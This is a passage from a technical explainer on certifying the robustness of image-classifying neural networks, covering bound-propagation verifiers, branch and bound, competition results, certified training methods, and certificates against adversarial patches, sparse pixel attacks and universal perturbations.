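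At $\epsilon = 0.3$ on MNIST, IBP certifies about 89% of the images and CROWN about 35%. Zhang and colleagues explain that a network trained with IBP learns weights for which the intervals are tight. When they trained with CROWN-IBP, its bounds started well above IBP's, but the average difference fell to nearly zero as training went on. IBP's advantage in the table therefore depends on how the network was trained.

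The comparison also depends on the slopes. With one hidden layer, setting $\alpha = 0$ for every unstable neuron guarantees a linear bound at least as good as IBP's, because each term in the sum is then at least as high as its value under IBP. A verifier can also compute both bounds and keep the higher one, since both are valid.

### Optimised slopes

CROWN chooses $\alpha$ separately for each neuron, without accounting for the effect on the final margin. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so α-CROWN uses gradient ascent to search for the slopes that give the highest lower bound on the margin. The search can stop at any point, and the bound will still be sound.

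In the rewritten network, leaving the slope $\alpha$ for $b$ adjustable gives a bound of $0.5 - 0.25\alpha$. The search lowers $\alpha$ from 1 to 0, which raises the bound to the exact minimum of 0.5. The slopes also affect the bounds on hidden neurons, and α-CROWN optimises these together with the final bounds, according to the tool descriptions in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

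Better slopes leave the bound at 0.25 for the original version of the network. The error there comes from the upper line of $h_2$, which has no adjustable slope, and the interval for $z_2$ is already exact.

### Branch and bound

Splitting the problem at the unstable neuron removes the remaining error. This gives the same two cases that showed the network is robust: $m = 2x_2 + 0.5$ where $z_2 \ge 0$, and $m = x_1 + x_2 + 0.5$ where $z_2 \le 0$. Over the whole box, the first expression is at least 0.5 and the second is at least 1, so the verifier finds the true minimum of 0.5.

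The bound for the second case is still loose. It is reached at $(0.5, 0)$, where $z_2$ is positive, so that point belongs only to the first case. β-CROWN brings the condition for each case into the bound. In the second case $x_1 - x_2$ is never positive, so adding a non-negative multiple of it cannot raise the expression:

$$m \;\ge\; x_1 + x_2 + 0.5 + \beta\,(x_1 - x_2), \qquad \beta \ge 0 .$$

With $\beta = 1$ the right-hand side becomes $2x_1 + 0.5$, which is at least 1.5, the exact minimum for this case. Gradient ascent can tune $\beta$, as it can $\alpha$, because every permitted value gives a valid bound.

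| Lower bound on the margin | Original network | Rewritten network |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| CROWN and CROWN-IBP | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| α-CROWN | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Branch and bound | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True minimum | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A real network has many unstable neurons, and just 30 of them allow more than a billion combinations of cases. Branch and bound avoids checking most of them. It computes a bound for each case and splits the case further only if the bound is not positive. Once every ReLU in a case is fixed, the network is linear there and a linear program can decide the case exactly, so the method is complete, given enough time. The theorem about $\max(x_1, x_2)$ does not limit it, because it uses a different enclosure for each case.

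The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these techniques and runs them on graphics processors. It also supports cutting planes, extra constraints that exclude impossible combinations of neuron values, and can use a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks. Some tools split the ranges of the inputs instead of the neurons. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, does this for smaller networks and problems, but it splits on the neurons for larger ReLU networks because an image has thousands of inputs.

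### What size of network can be verified?

The neural network verification competition, VNN-COMP, has compared such tools every year since 2020. Each task consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks.

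α,β-CROWN won in 2026. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. It also combines optimised slopes with branch and bound, and its two developers wrote it in two months, mostly with an AI coding tool.

The competition also gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound contributes. An entry called SuperSimple searches for counterexamples, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, without using branch and bound. It produced 544 proofs in total. On a malware classification benchmark it produced 120 proofs to the winner's 121, but on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, it produced 54 to the winner's 139. The comparison is imperfect because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

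The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on five image benchmarks, as Ladner and colleagues report them.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Residual networks on CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Residual network on TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Vision transformers on CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
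| Binarised networks on traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The first row's result is easy to overrate, even though it looks the most impressive, because it covers only 18 tasks, which range from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image. Proving that a very large network is robust to a one-pixel change can be much easier than proving that a small network is robust to changes in every pixel.

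The residual networks are better evidence of what is possible. They have 17 to 19 convolutional layers, and the verifier had 100 seconds per image. The benchmark leaves out images that plain CROWN could verify, so the verifier would succeed on a larger share of an ordinary test set. But the CIFAR-100 networks were trained with CROWN bounds, which makes them easier to verify than ordinary networks of the same size.

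Parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The transformers are tiny, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their tasks unresolved at a radius of only 1/255. Transformers contain operations such as softmax that are harder to bound with linear functions than a ReLU. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, but this result is hard to assess because the benchmark's designers removed most images with known adversarial examples and warn that the remaining tasks may not expose an unsound verifier. No tool proved any property of the binarised networks, where most weights are limited to $+1$ and $-1$.

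The verifier can run out of time even on networks trained for certification. One 2026 benchmark uses six networks trained with MTL-IBP. Its designer first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Across all six networks, 5% of the runs timed out. For a wide network on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 2/255$, 14.33% timed out. The verifier certified 60.28% of the images for that network, so finishing those runs could raise its certified accuracy to at most about 75%. For the same wide design trained at $\epsilon = 8/255$, only 1.32% of the runs timed out.

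## Why must networks be trained for certification, and how well do they then perform?

Verifiers that do well on networks trained for certification can certify very few images for most other networks. De Palma trained a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10 on attacked images at $\epsilon = 2/255$. It classified 88.23% of the unaltered test images correctly and withstood AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, on 73.26%. Yet a branch-and-bound verifier with up to 600 seconds per image certified only 1.2% of the first 500 images for this network, compared with 64.4% of the same images for a network of the same design that De Palma had trained for certification.

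Unstable neurons account for much of the difference. Mao and colleagues estimated their number by adding random noise to each MNIST image 50 times and counting the neurons that switched on or off. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, training on attacked images left fewer unstable neurons than ordinary training did. IBP training left about a third as many as EDAC, an advanced form of training on attacked images.

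The certified share can be well above zero when the radius is very small. De Palma also trained a network on attacked images from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, and the verifier certified 17.4% of the first 500 images at $\epsilon = 1/255$. Mao and colleagues report about 0% for their own network in this setting, but they extrapolated from ten images. If the true share were 17.4%, a sample of ten would contain no certified image about 15% of the time.

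### Two bounds on the worst-case loss

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training images. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which depends only on the margins $m_j$ between the true class and each other class $j$:

$$\ell(m) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-m_j}\Big).$$

Robust training would ideally minimise the highest loss the attacker can cause anywhere in the threat set. Computing that maximum exactly is as hard as verification, so both kinds of robust training replace it with something easier to compute.

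Adversarial training attacks each training image and minimises the loss on the altered image that the attack finds. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly changes the image in small steps that raise the loss, and moves the image back into the threat set whenever a step takes it outside. The loss PGD finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so minimising it does not guarantee that the network is robust.

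Certified training instead computes the loss $\ell$ from a verifier's lower bounds on the margins. The loss rises whenever a margin falls, so the result is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. If this bound is low, the worst-case loss must also be low.

The two-input network from the earlier sections shows why IBP training also makes a network easier to verify. Suppose the network separates two classes, so the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the margin. The margin is 1.5 on the unaltered input and 0.5 at worst, which gives losses of 0.20 and 0.47. An attack finds a loss somewhere between them. IBP's lower bound on the margin is $-0.5$, which gives a loss of 0.97. The rewritten version of the network computes the same margin, but IBP is exact for it, so its IBP loss is 0.47. IBP training therefore favours the weights that IBP can verify, whereas adversarial training does not favour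 either version.

### The CROWN-IBP loss and its schedule

Zhang and colleagues train with a mixture of three quantities:

$$\kappa\, \ell\big(m(x)\big) + (1-\kappa)\, \ell\big((1-\beta)\,\underline{m}_{\text{IBP}} + \beta\,\underline{m}_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second is the robust loss, computed from lower bounds on the margins. The weight $\kappa$ sets the balance between clean and robust performance, and $\beta$ sets how much the robust loss relies on the linear bound rather than the interval bound. Both are valid lower bounds, so their weighted average is too, and the robust loss remains an upper bound on the worst-case loss for any $\beta$ between 0 and 1.

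Training begins with a few ordinary passes through the data, after which $\epsilon$ rises gradually from zero to its target. At $\epsilon = 0$ the threat set contains only the original image and the bounds equal the true margins, so the weights can adapt while the bounds are still informative. Over the same period, $\kappa$ usually falls from 1 to 0.5 or 0, and $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0.

Zhang and colleagues start with $\beta = 1$ because early in training IBP's bounds are extremely loose, and training on them alone often diverges, while the linear bound is much tighter. They move to $\beta = 0$ because they suspect that linear bounds constrain the network too heavily once $\epsilon$ is large. In a small MNIST network trained with Wong and Kolter's relaxation, the weights of the second convolutional layer stopped growing, then began to shrink at about $\epsilon = 0.2$, when the verified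 error also started to climb. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing and the verified error barely rose. The evidence is thin because it comes from one layer of one small network, and Zhang and colleagues call their explanation a conjecture.

They made an exception for CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 2/255$, keeping $\beta$ at 1 throughout. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* supports that choice with a much later automated search over training settings. In that search, high final values of $\beta$ gave better certified accuracy at 2/255, while values near zero were essential at 8/255.

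### What CROWN-IBP achieved in 2019

Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN-IBP with IBP using the same architectures and schedules for $\kappa$. On MNIST they trained at a radius of 0.4 and tested at 0.3, and on CIFAR-10 they trained at a radius 10% larger than the test radius. The table shows results for their largest network, with the schedule that gave CROWN-IBP its lowest verified error.

| Data and test radius | IBP: clean error | IBP: verified error | CROWN-IBP: clean error | CROWN-IBP: verified error |
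|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\epsilon = 0.3$ | 2.12% | 8.47% | 1.82% | 7.02% |
| CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 2/255$ | 38.54% | 55.21% | 28.48% | 46.03% |
| CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 8/255$ | 59.41% | 71.22% | 54.02% | 66.94% |
| CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 16/255$ | 68.88% | 78.91% | 66.06% | 76.80% |

CROWN-IBP was better on both measures in every row. But at 8/255, the network that set the record misclassified 54.02% of the unaltered photographs. Ending with $\kappa = 0.5$ instead of 0 cut this clean error to 45.47% but raised the verified error to 69.55%.

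PGD fooled the 8/255 network on 65.42% of the images, only 1.5 points below the verified error. Most of the verified error therefore came from the network's actual mistakes, and a tighter verifier could have certified very few more images.

CROWN-IBP also trained more reliably than IBP. When $\epsilon$ rose quickly, IBP without the ordinary loss failed to converge on some of the 35 small and medium architectures tested.

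The comparison with earlier published results is less clear. Gowal and colleagues had reported a verified error of 68.44% at 8/255, with a clean error of 50.51%. According to Zhang and colleagues, who asked them about it, this result required an extra loss on attacked images, and without it IBP had a verified error of 73.52%. Later methods built on this combination of IBP and a loss on attacked images.

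### Why looser bounds can train better

On MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.3$, training with Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation produced a network with 43.1% verified error. Training with IBP reduced the verified error to about 8%, even though IBP's bounds are far looser on an untrained network.

Part of the explanation is that training can remove IBP's looseness, as it did in the previous section for the MNIST network that IBP verified far better than CROWN at $\epsilon = 0.3$. Loose initial bounds then matter only if they prevent training from reaching tight ones. The ramp-up and the early use of linear bounds address this problem.

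Linear bounds can also be harder to optimise. Mao and colleagues cite Lee and colleagues (2021) and Jovanović and colleagues (2022), who attribute the poor training results to loss surfaces that are less smooth, have jumps, or are highly sensitive to small changes in the weights. CROWN's rule for setting slopes shows how a jump can arise. Suppose a neuron's input lies between $-1$ and $u$, and the margin needs a lower bound on its output. If $u = 0.99$, CROWN uses slope 0, which gives a lower bound of 0. If a tiny weight update raises $u$ to 1.01, CROWN switches to slope 1 and the bound falls to $-1$. IBP gives 0 in both cases. Gradient descent relies on small weight changes having small effects, and the gradient before this update does not reflect the drop.

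These jumps cannot explain everything, since Wong and Kolter's relaxation uses a slope that changes smoothly with $l$ and $u$. Looser bounds also don't always train better. At 2/255, Zhang and colleagues did much better with the linear bound, and the 2026 search found the same after tuning both methods thoroughly. Certified accuracy was 60.94% for CROWN-IBP and 55.99% for IBP. At 8/255, IBP was slightly better, with 35.35% against 34.41%. Researchers have since tried to smooth the loss so that tighter bounds can train well, but according to Mao and colleagues, IBP's boxes remain the most effective.

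### Training without a true upper bound

Most later methods train on a loss that is no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss. This doesn't weaken the certificates, because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately. Training only has to produce an accurate network whose robustness the verifier can prove. IBP's full bound turned out to constrain the network more than this requires, so these methods use a weaker penalty.

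SABR applies IBP to only part of the threat set. As *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) describes it, SABR looks for the worst small box of half-width $\tau$ inside the full box of half-width $\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SABR}}(x, y) = \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon - \tau} \mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}(x', y, \tau).$$

An attack finds the centre $x'$, and IBP bounds the loss over the small box around it. In the two-input network, with $\tau = 0.1$, the attack lowers $x_2$ as far as it can, to 0.1, and IBP bounds the margin over the small box at 0.3. That is much closer to the true minimum of 0.5 than IBP's bound of $-0.5$ for the full region. The 0.3 happens to be a valid bound for the whole region, but in general the worst image may lie outside the small box. *Certified Training*, the paper that introduced SABR in 2022, claimed better clean and certified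 accuracy than every existing method on all the common benchmarks.

TAPS splits the network instead of the input region. It uses IBP for the first layers and a PGD attack for the rest, so that IBP's overestimate of the loss and the attack's underestimate partly cancel. STAPS does the same inside SABR's small box.

MTL-IBP simply averages the attack loss and the IBP loss. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) defines it as

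$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MTL-IBP}} = (1 - \alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}} .$$

Here $\alpha$ is a training weight, unrelated to the slope in CROWN. For the two-input network with $\alpha = 0.1$, the MTL-IBP loss is $0.9 \times 0.47 + 0.1 \times 0.97 = 0.52$ if the attack finds the worst input. The related CC-IBP averages the margins before computing the loss, which gives 0.51. The same work proves that CC-IBP's loss never exceeds MTL-IBP's when the loss function is convex, as cross-entropy is.

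SABR, MTL-IBP and CC-IBP are all expressive losses, which rise continuously from the attack loss to the full IBP loss as one parameter goes from 0 to 1. The useful values of this parameter can be very small. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* tested its own method on TinyImageNet with IBP weights between 0.05 and 0.0005. Lowering the weight at first improved both clean and certified accuracy, but below a certain point certified accuracy fell sharply while clean accuracy kept rising.

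That method is called AD-CERT. Like De Palma's CC-Dist, it uses an adversarially trained network as a teacher. CC-Dist trains the new network to match the teacher's internal features. AD-CERT trains it to give the same class probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the original, and adds the IBP loss to keep it verifiable. The teacher is almost impossible to certify in most of these settings, but it is more accurate than the networks it helps train.

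### Results in 2025 and 2026

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. Rows marked "retuned" come from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, which ran 300 training trials per method in each setting. Each retuned entry uses the listed configuration with the higher certified accuracy. De Palma's CC-Dist figures are averages over six runs, AD-CERT's come from the paper that introduced it, and the remaining figures come from Mao and colleagues' benchmark.

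| Training method | CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 2/255$ | CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 8/255$ | TinyImageNet, $\epsilon = 1/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99% | 48.51 / 35.28% | 26.77 / 19.82% |
| IBP, retuned | 69.18 / 55.99% | 50.98 / 35.35% | 32.12 / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11% | 48.25 / 32.59% | 28.44 / 22.14% |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.33 / 60.94% | 52.47 / 34.41% | 30.82 / 22.20% |
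| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61% | 52.71 / 35.34% | 30.58 / 20.96% |
| SABR, retuned | 80.15 / 64.44% | 54.93 / 34.96% | 40.61 / 28.86% |
| STAPS | 77.05 / 64.21% | 51.49 / 35.11% | 30.63 / 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41% | 54.28 / 35.41% | 35.97 / 27.73% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87 / 64.54% | 54.18 / 35.27% | 39.75 / 30.67% |
| CC-Dist | 81.59 / 64.43% | 55.18 / 35.05% | 43.86 / 27.61% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08% | 53.69 / 35.84% | 40.06 / 28.19% |

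At 2/255, the best certified accuracy has risen by about 11 points since CROWN-IBP's 53.97% in 2019, and clean accuracy has also risen. At 8/255, the best certified accuracy has risen only from CROWN-IBP's 33.06% in 2019 to 35.84%, the highest in the table. Plain IBP, the simplest method, is within 0.6 points of that figure. The differences among the newer methods at this radius are hard to interpret, since even the average of De Palma's six runs has a 95% confidence interval of ±0.50 points.

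Some of the apparent progress came from careless tuning of the older methods. Mao and colleagues found errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside the network. After they fixed these and tuned every method, the best method's lead over IBP on MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.3$ shrank from 0.52 points to 0.15. Further tuning then gave CROWN-IBP almost nine more points of clean accuracy and four of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* attributes much of the improvement in the older methods to bringing back the gradual change in $\kappa$, which later work had dropped as unnecessary.

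Tuning also makes it hard to say which method is best. The AD-CERT paper claims the highest certified accuracy on TinyImageNet among the methods it compares, but the retuned MTL-IBP is about 2.5 points higher. When the AD-CERT team reran CC-Dist on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with AD-CERT's settings and teacher, they certified 59.80% of the images, compared with De Palma's 64.43%. They acknowledge that tuning CC-Dist further might narrow the gap.

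Most of these numbers probably overstate how well the networks would do on new images, because researchers commonly choose training settings by looking at test-set results. The 2026 search did the same to keep its results comparable. When its authors instead chose settings using a fifth of the training images, the results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 were worse across the whole range of trade-offs. Setting those images aside may also have left fewer to train on, which could explain part of the drop.

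Accuracy is even lower on harder data. On ImageNet images downscaled to 64 by 64 pixels, CC-Dist reached 28.62% clean accuracy and 14.12% certified accuracy at $\epsilon = 1/255$.

### Is the loss of clean accuracy inherent?

AD-CERT's networks have the same architecture as their teachers, which helps to separate the accuracy lost in making a network robust from the accuracy lost in making that robustness provable. Mao and colleagues report the clean accuracy of the same architecture after ordinary training.

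| Setting | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, teacher | Clean, AD-CERT | Under attack, teacher | Under attack, AD-CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 99.50% | 99.47% | 99.25% | 98.97% | 98.55% |
| CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 2/255$ | 91.27% | 88.67% | 79.21% | 72.41% | 68.39% |
| CIFAR-10, $\epsilon = 8/255$ | 91.27% | 73.55% | 53.69% | 41.99% | 36.69% |
| TinyImageNet, $\epsilon = 1/255$ | 47.96% | 46.78% | 40.06% | 33.16% | 31.14% |

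On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial training, which uses no bounds, lowers clean accuracy by about 18 points. Training for certification lowers it by another 20 and also makes the network less robust against attack. Only the additional 20-point loss can be due to the bounds. If the adversarially trained teacher really is robust on most of the images where attacks fail, then a network of this size can be much more accurate and slightly more robust than the certified one, and the extra 20 points are lost in making robustness provable. But nobody has been able to verify the teacher, so its true robust accuracy could be far below the 42% measured under attack.

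Mao and colleagues found more direct evidence that IBP restricts the network too much at small radii. They compared certified accuracy with tightness, which measures how close IBP's intervals are to the correct ones. At the smaller radius on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the methods with the highest certified accuracy had the lowest tightness, which was close to zero for the best networks. These networks depend on branch and bound to make up for the loose intervals. At the larger radii this pattern disappeared, and weakening the penalty could reduce certified accuracy.

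ReLU networks may be part of the problem at 8/255, since a different architecture does better there. SortNet is 1-Lipschitz by design, meaning that its output cannot change by more than its input does, so the size of the margin is enough to certify an image without propagating bounds through the layers. It certifies 40.39% of the CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, 4.5 points more than AD-CERT, and De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limits there. But SortNet's clean accuracy is only 54.84%, about the same as the best ReLU networks, and it certifies only 56.94% of the images at 2/255.

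Some images may also be hard to certify with any method. On MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.3$, Mao and colleagues found that 452 of the 10,000 test images could not be certified for any of six networks. They would have expected no such images if the networks had failed independently. But all six training methods use IBP, so the shared failures could come from the images or from a weakness the methods share.

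## Can bound propagation certify against patches and universal triggers?

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* adapts IBP to patches by changing the input intervals. For a given patch position, each pixel inside the square can take any value in $[0, 1]$, and each pixel outside it is fixed at its actual value. IBP then propagates these intervals through the network as usual.

To certify against patches, the verifier has to compute separate bounds for each patch position. Even the smallest box that contains all the patched images contains every possible image, because every pixel lies under the patch at some position. An $\ell_\infty$ ball would also contain every possible image, because it would need a radius of 1 to include every patch.

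A square of $n \times n$ pixels has $(m - n + 1)^2$ positions on an image of $m \times m$ pixels. For a 5-by-5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image, which covers 2.4% of the pixels, that makes $28^2 = 784$ positions. The image gets a certificate only if

$$\min_{l}\; \underline{m}_j(l) > 0 \quad \text{for every wrong class } j,$$

where $\underline{m}_j(l)$ is IBP's lower bound on the margin over class $j$ when the patch is at position $l$. IBP costs about two forward passes per position, so one image needs the equivalent of nearly 1,600.

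The paper's attacks show why a proof might still be worthwhile. Local Gradient Smoothing, an earlier heuristic defence, suppresses regions of an image where the brightness changes abruptly. With a 42-by-42 patch in a corner of ImageNet photographs, the defended classifier kept 78% accuracy against an attack designed without accounting for the defence, but only 14% against one designed to account for it.

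### Training on a few positions

Checking 784 positions once per test image is tolerable, but checking them at every training step takes a lot of compute, so the paper also tests training on a sample of the positions. One version picks the sample at random. The other trains a second network to predict the margin at every position and uses the predictions to pick one position for each class. Few positions matter at any moment, because the worst margins for ten classes can come from at most ten positions.

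The table gives results for 5-by-5 patches on CIFAR-10. The first four rows are averages over three small networks.

| Positions used in training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 784 | 33.5% | 22.0% | 45.8 |
| 1 at random | 43.6% | 6.1% | 0.6 |
| 10 at random | 38.8% | 18.6% | 0.8 |
| 10 guided by predictions | 37.9% | 18.8% | 3.7 |
| 20 at random, larger network | 47.8% | 30.3% | 15.4 |

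For a fixed network, training on all patch positions gives the best certified accuracy. For a fixed amount of compute, it is better to sample positions and use the saved compute to train a larger network. Training that larger network on all positions would have taken almost 15 days. The prediction network adds little for the compute it uses. Sampling doesn't weaken the certificates, since the verifier still checks every position on the finished network.

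### How good are the results?

Xiang and colleagues compare their masking defence with these networks on CIFAR-10. They list IBP at 65.8% clean accuracy and 51.9% certified accuracy for patches covering 0.4% of the pixels, and at 47.8% and 30.8% for patches covering 2.4%, although the original paper gives the last figure as 30.3%. The larger network reaches about 89% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so training it to certify against the 2.4% patch lowers its clean accuracy by about 41 points.

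How a patch's influence spreads through a convolutional network helps to explain this. If the first layer slides a 3-by-3 filter over the image, a 5-by-5 patch away from the edges affects the output at 49 filter positions. At nine of them, the filter covers only patch pixels, so IBP has to allow those outputs the widest range that the filter can produce. A second such layer spreads the uncertainty to 81 positions and a fifth to 225, and the final layers then combine it with everything else. To keep the margins positive for all 784 patch positions, training must find weights that prevent any small region from deciding the answer, even when that region contains most of the object.

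Loose final bounds seem to matter less. In the paper's attack tests for 5-by-5 patches, IBP-trained networks had 33.9% clean accuracy, 29.1% accuracy under attack and 24.9% certified accuracy. A tighter verifier could certify only about four more points on the same weights, and the real gap may be smaller because the attack figure comes from 400 images and a fairly simple gradient attack. As with CROWN-IBP at 8/255, most of the accuracy is lost in training rather than verification.

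On ImageNet, the main obstacle is the amount of computation. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, a square covering 3% of the image has about 35,000 possible positions. Each pass through the network also processes 49 times as many pixels as on CIFAR-10, and there are 999 margins to bound instead of nine. Xiang and colleagues list IBP as computationally infeasible on both ImageNet and ImageNette, a ten-class subset with the same kind of photographs.

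### Other shapes and scattered pixels

A certificate for a square also covers every shape that fits inside it. Other shapes need their own boxes, but the network may not need retraining. The paper verified its largest networks, which were trained on squares, against other shapes with about the same number of pixels. On CIFAR-10 with 25 pixels, certified accuracy was 30.3% for squares, 30.1% for diamonds, 29.0% for straight lines and 25.1% for the worst rectangle. The paper calls the transfer surprisingly good, which is fair for CIFAR-10 but less so for MNIST, where certified accuracy with 25 pixels fell from 59.7% for squares to 32.4% for lines.

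In a sparse attack, the attacker may change any $k$ pixels, which need not touch. Checking every choice separately is hopeless, since a 28-by-28 image has about $2.4 \times 10^{12}$ sets of five pixels. The paper instead changes only the bounds on the first layer:

$$z_i - \sum_{\text{top } k} |W_{ij}| \;\le\; z_i' \;\le\; z_i + \sum_{\text{top } k} |W_{ij}| .$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's value on the unaltered image, $z_i'$ is its value under attack, and the sum is over the $k$ largest absolute weights in the neuron's row of the weight matrix. Input values lie between 0 and 1, so changing one input moves the neuron by at most the absolute value of that input's weight. After the first layer, ordinary IBP propagates the bounds, and a single run covers every choice of pixels.

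The drawback is that each neuron gets its own worst $k$ pixels, although the attacker has to choose one set for all of them. This affects convolutional networks most, because a 3-by-3 filter on a greyscale image has only nine weights. With $k = 4$, the bound assumes that the attacker controls the four most important pixels under the filter, at every location at once. In a fully connected layer, four weights out of 784 are usually a small share of the total. On MNIST with $k = 4$, a fully connected network reached 90.8% certified accuracy and a convolutional one 75.9%. The first figure is almost as high as the 91.5% for 2-by-2 patches, even though the sparse attack includes every such patch.

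On CIFAR-10, the fully connected network certified 31.2% of the images at $k = 4$ and 25.6% at $k = 10$. Random Ablation, which classifies many copies of an image with most pixels hidden, certified 61.3% and 45.0%, but it used a much larger network and its guarantee holds only with high probability. IBP's figures may also be too high, because the formula as printed counts single entries of a weight row, and a colour pixel has three.

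Linear bounds can handle sparse attacks in a similar way. The backward pass gives the verifier a linear function of the input, from which it subtracts the $k$ largest decreases that individual pixels can cause. These decreases depend on the actual pixel values. For example, a pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1. But the verifier also needs bounds on the hidden neurons, and each of those is again computed for its own worst set of pixels. Deng, He and colleagues (2026) report in *FocusBranch* that these bounds are too loose for larger values of $k$.

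To tighten the bound, Deng and colleagues use a form of branch and bound that splits on which pixels the attacker changes. Suppose the attacker may change five pixels and the first bound fails. The verifier can consider each pixel in turn as one of the five, which leaves four free choices and tightens the bound. It can also group pixels, require a certain number of the changes to fall inside a group, and skip all the cases within that group if the group's bound is positive. If the bound still fails once all five pixels are fixed, a mixed-integer solver decides that case exactly. At five pixels, the method verified 87.2% of the candidate cases on fully connected networks and 85.9% on convolutional ones, against 42.5% and 61.4% for the best earlier tool. Most of these cases come from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, whose images are small and greyscale, and only ten images come from CIFAR-10.

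### One pattern for many images

The toaster sticker and most backdoor triggers are single patterns meant to work on many images. So far, every certificate has allowed the attacker a separate pattern for each image, which is a stronger attack. If no pattern in the threat set can fool the network on an image, then no shared pattern can either. For faint perturbations $\delta$ and $n$ images, this gives

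$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} c_i(\delta) \;\;\ge\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\, \min_{\delta_i}\, c_i(\delta_i),$$

where $c_i(\delta)$ is 1 if the network classifies $x_i + \delta$ correctly and 0 otherwise. The left side is the accuracy under the worst shared perturbation. Ordinary certified accuracy is a lower bound on the right side, so it is a valid bound on the left side too.

Certified accuracy can be a very pessimistic estimate of accuracy under a shared perturbation, though. For example, suppose a classifier labels a number by its sign, and the two test inputs are 0.3 and $-0.3$. If the attacker may add anything between $-0.5$ and 0.5, each input can be pushed across zero, so neither gets a certificate. But the first must be shifted left and the second right, so any single shift leaves at least one of them correct. Worst-case accuracy under a shared perturbation is therefore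 50%, while certified accuracy is zero.

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, keep track of this conflict. They run linear bound propagation with the shared perturbation as the variable, which gives a bound for each image $i$ and each wrong class $j$:

$$m_{i,j}(x_i + \delta) \;\ge\; a_{i,j}\,\delta + b_{i,j} .$$

Zeng and colleagues search for the one $\delta$ that leaves the fewest images with all their bounds positive, whereas an ordinary verifier would minimise each bound separately. In the example, the bounds are $0.3 + \delta$ and $0.3 - \delta$, so at least one is positive for every $\delta$. The search is a mixed-integer program with yes-or-no variables for the images and their classes, about 1,000 for 100 images and ten classes. That number doesn't grow with the size of the network, because the linear bounds have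 already replaced the network.

The table shows some of their results, averaged over three runs on 100 random images each.

| Network and radius | Separate perturbations | Shared perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, $\epsilon = 8/255$ | 52.33% | 63.33% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, $\epsilon = 4/255$ | 41.67% | 45.33% |
| MNIST, large convolutional, $\epsilon = 8/255$ | 0% | 0% |
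| CIFAR-10, residual (2B), $\epsilon = 3/255$ | 28.67% | 33.00% |
| CIFAR-10, residual (4B), $\epsilon = 3/255$ | 0% | 0% |

The MNIST networks were trained normally and the CIFAR-10 networks adversarially. Requiring all images to share one perturbation gains up to 11 points on these networks, but nothing where the linear bounds are very loose. This is because a loose bound can be negative even at $\delta = 0$, where the network makes no mistake, and the search will find any single $\delta$ that makes the bounds fail for all the images.

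The result is also a different sort of guarantee. It limits how many images one pattern can fool, without showing which images are safe. And a limit for 100 chosen images means little for the rest, so Zeng and colleagues extend it to the whole population from which the images come. With probability at least $1 - \xi$ over the random choice of images, accuracy under every shared perturbation is at least the certified share minus a correction $t$, given by

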